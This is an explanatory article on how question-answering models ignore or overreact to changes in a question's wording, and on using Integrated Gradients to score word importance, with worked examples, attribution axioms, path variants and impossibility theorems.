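# Undersensitivity and Oversensitivity of Question-Answering Models, Probed with Integrated Gradients

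## When a model ignores a question's words or overreacts to them

A question-answering model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that answers questions using a source it is given, such as a photograph, a table or a passage of text. A reliable model changes its answer when a changed word calls for a new one, and keeps its answer when only the phrasing has changed. Models can fail in either way, and researchers have built tests for both failures since about 2017.

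Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, give an example of a model ignoring a question's words. They showed an image question-answering network a photograph of a building and asked, "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" The network correctly answered "very". It gave the same answer when they changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", and when they asked how soon the bricks were fading or how fast the bricks were speaking.

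### The two failures

Undersensitivity, which several papers call "overstability", is the failure in the bricks example. The model's output stays the same after a meaning-changing edit, which is one that changes the right answer or leaves none. Oversensitivity is when the output changes after a meaning-preserving edit, which keeps the right answer the same. If the output is a number, such as an essay mark, a change far larger than the edit warrants also counts as oversensitivity.

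| | The model's answer stays the same | The model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The right answer stays the same** | Sound behaviour | Oversensitivity |
| **The right answer changes or no longer exists** | Undersensitivity | Sound behaviour, if the new answer is right |

The condition in the last cell matters because a model can react to an edit and still be wrong. Every entry in the table also depends on someone's judgement of how the edit affected the right answer. That judgement is easy for "spherical" but harder when the new word is a near-synonym of the one it replaced.

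A model can be both undersensitive and oversensitive, because it can be sensitive to the wrong words. Suppose its answers depend mostly on words like "how" and "many". Edits to the nouns will then do nothing, while a stray "many" in a harmless phrase may change the answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues found roughly this in the network that answered the bricks question. The words that most often carried the greatest weight were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how", and informative nouns often carried very little. When the researchers put a content-free phrase (one that does not change the question's meaning) such as "in not many words" in front of the questions, many right answers became wrong. A model can also have one failure without the other. A program that answers "yes" to everything is completely undersensitive but has no oversensitivity, so a good result on a test for one failure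 is no evidence about the other.

Work from 2025 found both failures in much larger models. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six frontier language models edited programming exercises and ran the resulting code against the original exercises' tests. When 90% of the prompt was deleted, the code still passed in 85% of cases, which looks more like recall of a familiar solution than a reading of what remained. The models also often ignored edits that changed the meaning. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) documents the opposite failure in models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often changed their answers after a harmless rephrasing or a shift of a few pixels. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that adding detail to a question without changing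 the right answer lowered the accuracy of three such models in most cases. In *PARC* (2025), models coped better with simple rewording than with edits that changed the expected answer, so the balance between the failures may depend on the edit. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in these studies, so the results are evidence only that scale alone had not removed the problem by 2025.

### Why test accuracy reveals neither

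The standard measure of a question-answering model is the share of held-out test questions it answers correctly. Each question normally appears in only one wording, so the score does not show how the model would have answered if a word had been different. This matters because models can often answer correctly without using the whole question.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in VQA 1.0, the dataset that contains the bricks question, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" is the right answer to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest or looking at the picture, gives 87% accuracy. Part of the reason is that people wrote the questions while looking at the picture, and people rarely ask about a clock tower unless there is one.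 The dataset's creators, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), had already trained a network on the questions alone in *VQA*, and it reached 50.39% accuracy, compared with 57.75% for the version that also received the image.

A model trained on such data can learn to answer "2" to "how many" questions regardless of what they ask it to count. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes this habit in the image-question models of the time. The habit improves test scores because the test questions have the same skew. Goyal and colleagues reduced the skew by finding, for most questions, a second, similar picture with a different answer. The strongest network they tried, trained on the old data, scored 60.36% on the old validation questions and 54.22% on the balanced ones. However, the wording is the same for both pictures in a pair, so even a good score on the pairs does not rule out undersensitivity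 to the words of the question.

Oversensitivity goes unnoticed for a related reason. The training and test questions usually come from the same pool of writers, who share habits of phrasing. If hardly anyone in that pool begins a question with "in not many words", the phrase's effect on the model barely affects the test score. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) makes the general point that a model that relies on superficial cues can do well on average as long as the cues are right most of the time.

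### Three tasks and the systems of 2018

Mudrakarta and colleagues examined one system for each of three tasks. Newer models have replaced those systems, but later audits followed the pattern of these experiments.

**Images.** VQA 1.0 has 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs, each question answered by ten people. An answer earns one third credit for each person who gave it, up to full credit. The network under test comes from *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (Kazemi and Elqursh, 2017). One component turns the photograph into a grid of numerical features. Another, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), processes the question word by word and updates a summary of it. The summary determines how much weight each region of the photograph receives, and a final component selects one of the 3,000 most frequent answers in the training data. The network always selects an answer from that list,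 even when the question is nonsensical, such as one about speaking bricks. Its accuracy was 61.1% on the validation questions, while the best system at the time reached 66.7%.

*Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015) introduced WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. One table lists Olympic Games with the number of nations at each, and one question about it is how many more participants there were in 1900 than in the first year (24 − 14 = 10). The test tables do not appear in the training data, so a model has to handle column headings it has not seen. *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and colleagues, 2016) describes a model, Neural Programmer, that answers by assembling a four-step program. At each step it picks one of 15 operations and a column of the table.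 To name the person with the lowest score, for instance, it can pick "reset" twice, which leaves every row selected, then "min" on the score column and "print" on the name column.

Neural Programmer was trained on final answers, not correct programs, so a faulty program that happened to produce the right answer counted as a success. Asked which nation earned the most gold medals, it used the operation "first", which picks the top row. The answer was right because the table was already in order of rank. Neelakantan and colleagues reported 34.1% accuracy on the development questions, and the copy that Mudrakarta and colleagues trained for their tests reached 33.5%. Even the best conventional system reached only about 37%.

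**Passages.** *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Every answer is a span, meaning an unbroken stretch of the paragraph. The system tested was the network from *QANet* (Yu, Dohan and colleagues, 2018), which relates the paragraph's words to one another and to the question. It then gives each position in the paragraph one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it, and chooses the span with the highest product of the two.

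Two measures are standard for answers of this kind, and both disregard punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers that people gave. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer, and R the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the model's, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

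If a model answers "monsoon trough" and the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough", the exact match score is 0. Precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4, because "the" does not count, so F1 is about 0.67. When a question has several reference answers, the best score counts. The model's F1 is the average over all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues reported an F1 of 84.6. The dataset's original estimate of human performance was 86.8 on F1 and 77.0% on exact match.

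In the first version of SQuAD, every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a model could pick the span that seemed most related to the question without checking whether the text supported it. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to create SQuAD 2.0. Paid workers wrote these questions so that the paragraph would contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, so a model should abstain, which scores 1, while any other response scores 0. The best system they tested reached an F1 of 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 89.5 for people. The same design had reached 85.8 on the first version.

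Unanswerable questions matter for testing undersensitivity because many edits that change a question's meaning leave it without an answer. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 can label such a question unanswerable, but one trained on the first version must give an answer, so an unchanged answer from it is harder to interpret.

### Embeddings and gradients

Each of these networks converts every word into an embedding, a list of numbers (300 in Kazemi and Elqursh's network) that represents the word as a point in a space. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up close together. Neelakantan and colleagues got no improvement from embeddings learned in advance from general text, and suggested this might be because such embeddings put "maximum" and "minimum" near each other, even though the two words call for opposite operations in a question about a table.

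Once the words are numbers, calculus applies to them. Write F(x) for the probability that the network gives to one answer, say "very", where x is the full list of numbers for the question. The gradient of F is the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ, one for each number, and each states how fast the probability rises or falls as that number alone moves. For a small change δ to the input,

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + Σᵢ (∂F/∂xᵢ) δᵢ.

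Networks are trained using gradients, so the software to compute them already exists. A large gradient at the numbers for "how" and a tiny one at the numbers for "symmetrical" would suggest, but only weakly, that the adjective has little effect on the answer. The evidence is weak because the approximation holds only close to x, and replacing a word moves the input far from x. Integrated Gradients, the method that Mudrakarta and colleagues used, adds up gradients along a path from an empty question to the real one.

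### Where the two ideas come from

Jia and Liang observed in 2017 that image classifiers can be too sensitive, treating two pictures as different because of noise that no person would notice, whereas reading models can be too stable. For example, a reading model may treat a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 as equivalent to one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. Mudrakarta and colleagues extended the idea from the passage to the question, and to images and tables.

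Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested dialogue systems with edits that should change a reply and edits that should not. They scored one system, which gave technical support for the Ubuntu operating system, by F1 on the technical verbs in its replies, compared with the original human reply. Machine-made paraphrases of the input lowered the score from 5.94 to 4.25, although they were meant to preserve its meaning. Negating the input's main verb gave a score of 6.06, although it should have moved the system's replies away from the original human reply. Averages this low are weak evidence about any single reply, but they suggest that the same model overreacted to paraphrasing and ignored negation.

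Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) chose the word "undersensitivity" in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* and define it as the complement of oversensitivity. They classify one attack differently from Jia and Liang, who added a distracting sentence to a passage and saw models switch to a wrong answer. Jia and Liang blamed overstability, because the models had failed to tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares its words. Welbl and colleagues list the same attack under oversensitivity. Overstability is the suspected cause of the error, while oversensitivity describes the observed change in the answer. By the definitions in the table, the attack tests oversensitivity because the model's answer changes although the right answer stays the same.

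To audit a model for both failures, an auditor first uses Integrated Gradients to score how much each question word contributes to the answer, and checks that the scores match what the model relies on. The auditor then deletes and replaces words to look for undersensitivity, and makes harmless edits to look for oversensitivity. If the model fails, its developers can retrain it and the auditor can run the tests again. The same steps apply to neural networks that mark essays, where an error can lower a student's grade.

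## Computing word importance with Integrated Gradients

An attribution is a number that measures how much an input word contributes to the model's output. A question word with an attribution close to zero is a good candidate to change, because the model may well give the same answer. Integrated Gradients (IG) computes an attribution for each input word from the network's gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method, and Sundararajan and Taly later used it in the bricks experiment.

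### The formula

IG compares the real input with a baseline, which is an uninformative input such as an empty question. As before, F is the output under study and x is the list of numbers for the question. Write x′ for the corresponding list for the baseline. The attribution to the i-th number is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is a point on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the question (α = 1). The integral averages the partial derivative along this line. IG multiplies this average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the change in the i-th number from baseline to question, to get the part of the change in F that it attributes to that number. A number that is the same in both inputs therefore gets an attribution of zero.

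The gradient at the question alone is not enough to measure a word's importance, because outputs level off. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, so x would seem not to matter, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. On the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2 and IG gives 2 × 1/2 = 1. Similarly, once a network assigns an answer a probability of 99%, that probability can barely rise, and the gradient can be tiny even for the words that made it so high.

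### A worked example and the 5% check

Suppose a question has two words, each represented by a single number that is 0 when the word is absent and 1 when it is present. The probability of the answer is

F = 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.2ab.

The first word adds 0.6 on its own, and the second adds 0.2 only if the first is there too. F is 0.1 at the baseline (0, 0) and 0.9 at the full question (1, 1). On the line between them a = b = α, so

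∂F/∂a = 0.6 + 0.2b = 0.6 + 0.2α, which averages 0.7, and

∂F/∂b = 0.2a = 0.2α, which averages 0.1.

Each number changes by 1, so the attributions are 0.7 and 0.1. They sum to 0.8, the full rise in F. IG splits the joint effect of 0.2 equally between the two words.

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so the software averages the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues use the right-hand end of each interval, so with four steps the values of α are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their average is 0.625 instead of 0.5, which makes both attributions too high.

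| Steps | First word | Second word | Sum | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.725 | 0.125 | 0.85 | 6.25% |
| 20 | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.81 | 1.25% |
| Exact integral | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0% |

The auditor can measure this error without knowing the exact attributions, because they must sum to F(x) − F(x′), which can be computed with two runs of the model. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the approximate attributions within 5% of this difference, and they advise adding steps until the two are close. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020) applied IG to essay-scoring networks, using 20 to 50 steps and requiring an error below 5%. In the table, the 20-step result meets that limit but the four-step result does not. The example is an easy case because its gradients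 change steadily along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network whose gradients changed far less regularly.

A small error in the sum does not guarantee accurate scores for single words, because errors of opposite sign cancel. If F = 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.2a² − 0.2b², four steps give scores of 0.75 for a and −0.25 for b. Their sum, 0.5, is correct, but the true attributions are 0.7 and −0.2, so the second word's score is 25% too large in magnitude. Doubling the number of steps and checking whether any word's score changes is a sensible extra precaution. Both checks test only how accurately the integral is computed. Accurate scores can still be a poor guide to what the model relies on, which requires separate tests.

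### The axioms

Attributions are hard to check because nobody knows how much each word truly contributed. Sundararajan and colleagues considered testing attribution methods by altering the top-ranked inputs and measuring how far the output fell. They concluded that this test could not distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test input. They therefore started from axioms, which are properties that a sound method should have. In the table, Aᵢ(F) is the attribution a method gives to input i for the function F.

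| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the baseline differ in one place only and the outputs differ, that place gets a non-zero attribution | If xⱼ = x′ⱼ for all j ≠ i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ(F) ≠ 0 |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | An input that never affects the output gets zero | If ∂F/∂xᵢ = 0 everywhere, then Aᵢ(F) = 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that always give the same output get the same attributions | If F(x) = G(x) for all x, then A(F) = A(G) |
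| Completeness | The attributions sum to the change in output | Σᵢ Aᵢ(F) = F(x) − F(x′) |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions | A(cF + dG) = cA(F) + dA(G) |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines get equal attributions | If swapping xᵢ and xⱼ never changes F, xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ(F) = Aⱼ(F) |

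The plain gradient violates sensitivity (a), as the levelled-off function showed. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid this failure by working backwards through the network with finite differences instead of gradients. But their results depend on how the network is built, so two networks that answer every question identically could get different word scores, which violates implementation invariance.

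IG satisfies all six. Completeness takes two lines to prove. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), so that the chain rule gives g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ. Then

F(x) − F(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x).

Sensitivity (a) follows. IG gives zero to every input that did not change, so the whole difference goes to the one that did.

The proof requires the gradient to exist almost everywhere on the line. ReLU networks have kinks where it does not exist, but these do no harm if the line only crosses them. If the line runs along a kink, IG can be undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of F = max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the partial derivatives do not exist at any point.

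### What the uniqueness results assume

The 2017 paper also argued that IG is the natural choice among all possible methods, though later work found errors in both steps of the argument. The paper first claimed that any method with implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness must be a path method, meaning one that integrates gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. It then claimed that only the straight path preserves symmetry.

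The first step used a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004 about sharing the cost of a project among its participants. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, point out that neither assumption holds for a neural network, because increasing an input can lower the output and attributions can be negative. They show that the claim is false without these assumptions, because the four axioms are also satisfied by a path that doubles back on itself, which Friedman's theorem does not cover.

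Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity: if F never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their real values, no attribution is negative. For functions with continuous derivatives, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never reverse the direction of any input. The result extends to common networks with ReLU and max functions, with conditions on how the paths meet the points where the network is not differentiable. IG belongs to this family, but so does the Shapley value, which averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added.

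The second step fails because the symmetry axiom restricts a method only when two interchangeable inputs have equal values and equal baselines. Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas showed in 2021 that a method can satisfy the axiom by following the straight line in those cases and a different path in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when an input changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They prove that IG is the only method with both properties among those that use a single path that never doubles back.

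They prove three further results that do not assume a path in advance:

- IG is the only method with linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Proportionality means that if F depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each attribution is proportional to the input's value.
- IG is the only method with linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b) and symmetric monotonicity. The last of these requires that if one input has at least as steep an effect as another everywhere, its attribution per unit of change is at least as large. For networks with ReLUs the theorem needs either non-decreasing positivity as well or a version of monotonicity that does not use derivatives.
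- For smooth (analytic) functions, IG is the only method that divides a product of powers in proportion to the powers and whose attributions converge as polynomial approximations of F improve. For a function such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with baseline zero, the first input gets 100/101 of the credit. The Shapley value would give each input half.

Justifying IG by its uniqueness therefore means accepting one of these sets of axioms, and some of the axioms are debatable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves say that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining networks, and they doubt that a single best method exists. IG and the Shapley value, for example, can disagree. If F = min(x₁, x₂) and the inputs move in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input along the whole line, whereas the Shapley value gives half to each.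 Sundararajan and colleagues said that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

### Choices the auditor makes

The output to explain depends on the model. For the image network, Mudrakarta and colleagues explained the probability of its chosen answer. For Neural Programmer, they explained the choices of operation and column, which lets an auditor see which words in "which nation earned the most gold medals?" led the model to pick the top row. Parekh and colleagues explained the essay's mark. For a passage model such as QANet, the auditor must choose between the start probability, the end probability and their product.

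Another option is the logit, the raw score that the network gives an answer before it converts all the scores into probabilities. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it. Unlike a probability, an answer's logit doesn't depend on the scores of rival answers. A word can raise the probability of "very" just by lowering the score of "slightly", but this leaves the logit of "very" unchanged.

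IG gives an attribution to each number in a word's embedding. Summing these attributions for each word gives one score per word and preserves completeness, since the total does not change. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also sums in this way. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) instead computes the length of a vector for each word, which is the square root of a sum of squares. A length is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the output, and the lengths need not sum to the change in F. The plain sum is better for an audit because it shows which words count against the chosen answer.

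**The baseline.** Attributions explain the change from the baseline, so a different baseline can give very different scores for the same model and question. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a product of two inputs, and the same happens in the worked example. If the baseline is (1, 0), with the first word already present, the attributions change from 0.7 and 0.1 to 0 and 0.2. Both pairs are correct, but the first explains the effect of the whole question, while the second explains the effect of adding the second word.

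Mudrakarta and colleagues used an empty question, made of the padding symbols that fill out short questions to a fixed length, and kept the image, table or passage unchanged. Their attributions therefore explain how the question moves the network away from the answer it would give without one. Parekh and colleagues studied a scorer that compares each essay with stored examples, and they likewise emptied the essay but kept the examples. They reasoned that an empty essay should get a mark of 0, so the attributions would sum to the whole mark. However, the lowest possible marks on two of their eight essay tasks were 1 and 2, and a network may not output 0 for an input it has never seen. It is safer to record F(x′) and say that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′).

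Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that contains no information and gives a model output near zero. For text, they used all-zero embeddings. No real word has such an embedding, but they argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit. For language models trained to fill in hidden words, the mask symbol that marks a hidden word is an alternative. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared mask symbols with padding. For inputs of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model's output was 0.08 with mask symbols and 0.69 with padding. For a single token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so neither baseline was neutral for very short inputs.

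Mudrakarta and colleagues excluded every question for which the network gave the same top answer when the question was empty, because there is then no change of answer to attribute to the words. Auditors who do the same should still count these questions, because the picture alone determined the answer, which makes undersensitivity especially likely. There were probably many of them, since the image network kept 44.3% of its original accuracy on empty questions. The rule also excludes some questions for which IG could still be informative. If the probability of "very" rises from 0.4 to 0.9 when the question is added, the top answer may be the same, but IG can still divide the increase of 0.5 among the words.

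### Other paths

Points on the straight line are blends of an empty question and a real one, and the network's training data contained no such blends. Several later methods change the path, and some also change the baseline.

Sequential Integrated Gradients, proposed by Joseph Enguehard in 2023, computes a separate path for each word. It moves only that word's embedding from the baseline to its real value and leaves the rest of the sentence in place, so every point on the path is close to a normal sentence. By completeness, a word's total on its own path equals the fall in F when the baseline replaces that word alone. In the worked example, the first word gets F(1, 1) − F(0, 1) = 0.8 and the second gets F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) = 0.2. These sum to 1.0, although F rose by only 0.8, because both scores include the words' joint effect. The method needs one path per word, so a ten-word question takes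 about ten times as much computation as IG with the same number of steps. An auditor who needs only a word's total can get it from two runs of the model.

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, replace both the path and the baseline. They are concerned that much of a straight path can lie where the output barely changes, and that irrelevant gradients accumulate there as noise. Their method starts from the real input and changes it step by step so that the network's internal representation of it approaches that of a reference example from another class. These steps form the path, and the input produced by the last step becomes the baseline. The attributions therefore explain why the model chose one class over another, which can be more useful than comparing the input with an empty question. They tested the method mainly on images but also on TREC, a dataset of questions. For text, the drawback is that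 the baseline is a list of numbers that need not correspond to actual words.

In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) replace IG's straight line with a geodesic, here the path along which the output changes least in total. They trained a small network to separate two crescents of points, and its output was almost flat except at the boundary between them. IG gave quite different attributions to points with nearly the same output, because some of the straight lines ran mostly through the steep region. Large positive and negative attributions cancelled in the sum, so completeness still held and checking it would not have revealed the problem.

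To prevent this, Salek and Enguehard propose a stricter property, that the absolute values of the attributions sum to the absolute change in output. They state a theorem that a path has this property exactly when it is a geodesic, but the theorem cannot hold in general. For F = 2a − b, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) attributes 2 to a and −1 to b. The absolute values sum to 3 while F rises by 1, even on the straight line, which is a geodesic by their definition. The property would also be a poor requirement for word scores, because one word can lower a probability that another raises.

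The geodesic paths may still be useful in practice, since they gave better results than IG on the crescents and on photographs by the measures used. The experiments did not include text, however. One version of the method searches for a path through sampled points. With 10 steps and 5 neighbours per point, it needs 50 gradients per input, the same as IG with 50 steps, but the search takes additional time. For large inputs such as images, it uses an approximation that requires further tuning.

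### Models that generate text

Most current language models are autoregressive, meaning they write an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. Choosing a token is a classification over the vocabulary, so IG applies to each choice separately. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for translation in 2017 and traced the German "und" mostly to the English "and". If the whole answer is a single token, such as "2" or "yes", the method is the same as for the older networks.

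Longer answers require more computation. With 20 steps per token, a 200-token answer takes 4,000 gradient computations, each a forward and a backward pass through the model. *Jacobian Scopes* puts the computation for IG at about 20 times that of its own method, which uses a single gradient. The log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and IG is linear, so an auditor can reduce the computation by holding the answer's text fixed and explaining the sum in one run of 20 steps. Some alternatives to IG also require a lot of computation. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), one needs many forward passes and another needs a second language model to propose replacement words.

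The baseline is also harder to choose for autoregressive models, because they do not learn a symbol for missing text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs to them. In the tests in *Jacobian Scopes*, large gradients near the baseline, where the input was least like real text, dominated the result. Early tokens received too much weight, and the scores obscured the word "Columbia", on which the prediction depended. *Jacobian Scopes* concludes that IG performs poorly on large language models. However, it used vector lengths instead of signed sums, so the result is stronger evidence against the integration path than against IG as auditors normally compute it.

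Explaining each token from the prompt alone also misses indirect influence. Suppose a model works out a sum in its first sentence and states the result in its second. The second sentence may depend mostly on the first, and only through it on the numbers in the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, developed a method called CAGE to trace such routes. It works in four steps:

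1. Compute attributions for every generated token, both to the prompt and to the earlier generated tokens, with IG or another method.
2. Set the negative attributions to zero and scale the rest so that those for each generated token sum to 1. Put them in a square table A, with one row and one column for every token.
3. Add up the influence along all routes: Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. A covers direct influence, A² covers routes through one intermediate token, and so on.
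4. Add the rows of Y for the part of the answer under study, and read off the columns for the prompt.

Suppose the first generated token depends 0.8 on prompt word p and 0.2 on prompt word q. The second depends 0.7 on the first generated token and 0.3 on q. If we count only direct influence, p contributes nothing to the second token. CAGE gives p a share of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and q a share of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

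Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They ran IG with 20 steps from the embedding of the end-of-text token, and scored sentences instead of tokens to limit computation. One test inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured the share of relevant sentences that received roughly their fair part of the attribution. With IG, CAGE raised this share from 0.551 to 0.635 on the smaller Llama model and from 0.382 to 0.414 on the smaller Qwen model, but made almost no difference on the two larger models (0.160 to 0.151 and 0.582 to 0.580). But on tests that delete the top-ranked sentences, CAGE improved the results in every comparison.

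After the second step, CAGE lacks two properties that an auditor may want: the scores no longer sum to the change in probability, and a word that lowered the probability looks the same as a word with no effect. Walker and Ewetz accept these losses because negative values make the sums over routes unstable. A reasonable compromise is to use ordinary IG for short answers and CAGE when the model reasons at length before it answers.

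Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that first-order methods miss too much of what happens when a model generates text. They add second derivatives and a measure of how much masking a token changes the model's predictions, and they report more faithful attributions than existing methods. The worked example shows part of the problem. IG counts the joint effect of the two words, but we can't tell from the scores 0.7 and 0.1 that the second word matters only when the first is present.

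Diffusion language models start with an answer made up of masked tokens and fill it in over several rounds. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* computes IG separately in each round, from a missing-prompt baseline to the real prompt, so the scores sum to the prompt's effect in that round. The baseline is less of a problem for these models because they saw masked text throughout training.

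## Checking whether the importance scores are right

IG can give a word an attribution of exactly zero even when the model's output depends on it. This matters when looking for undersensitivity, because words with attributions near zero are the natural ones to edit. The 5% check does not detect this problem because it only measures numerical accuracy.

### When a zero is misleading

Take another two-word question, with a and b again marking whether each word is present. This time the probability of the answer is

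F = 0.3 + 0.4a + 0.4b(a − 0.5).

F rises from 0.3 for the empty question to 0.9 for the full one. On the straight line between them a = b = α, so

∂F/∂a = 0.4 + 0.4α, which averages 0.6, and

∂F/∂b = 0.4(α − 0.5), which averages 0.

The attributions are 0.6 for the first word and 0 for the second, and they sum to the full rise in F, as completeness requires. Yet removing the second word lowers F from 0.9 to 0.7. Its attribution is 0 because the gradient for b climbs from −0.2 at the baseline to +0.2 at the full question, so the two halves of the path cancel. The second word counts against the answer when the first word is absent and in favour of it when the first word is present.

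With 20 steps, IG gives the two words scores of 0.61 and 0.01. Their sum is within 3.4% of the correct total, so the result passes the 5% check even though the second word's score is too low. The Shapley value doesn't fix this, since it gives similar scores of 0.6 and 0. Using a baseline that keeps the first word helps, because IG then gives the second word 0.2.

The opposite error is also possible, where a word has a large attribution but removing it doesn't change the answer. If F = 0.1 + 0.8(a + b − ab), either word alone raises F from 0.1 to 0.9. IG gives each word 0.4, but removing just one leaves F at 0.9. A question that contains both "how many" and "number" might behave like this.

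### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a whole class of methods can fail in this way. In its setup, a user wants to know how a model's output behaves when one input feature moves by up to some distance δ from its real value. The user sees only the attributions and must choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output stays flat or that it rises.

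Let p₀ be the user's worst-case chance of choosing correctly among models that fit the first hypothesis, and p₁ the same for the second. The main theorem states that

p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat it. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. IG qualifies, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value.
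- The feature can take a continuous range of values around its real one, and the baseline lies further away than δ.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that follow either hypothesis near the input and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Networks with ReLUs meet this condition at moderate size.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but get the same attribution. Suppose each model has a single feature, whose real value is 1 and whose baseline is 0, and let δ be 0.2. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), whatever the model outputs between those points. Model A outputs 0.5 everywhere. Model B's output falls linearly from 0.5 at 0 to 0.3 at 0.8, then rises linearly to 0.7 at 1.2. Both models output 0.5 at 0 and at 1, so both get an attribution of zero. But increasing the feature from 1 to 1.2 raises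 B's output by 0.2 and leaves A's unchanged. Changing both models' baseline output by the same amount can make their shared attribution any other value, so the score alone never shows which of the two models produced it.

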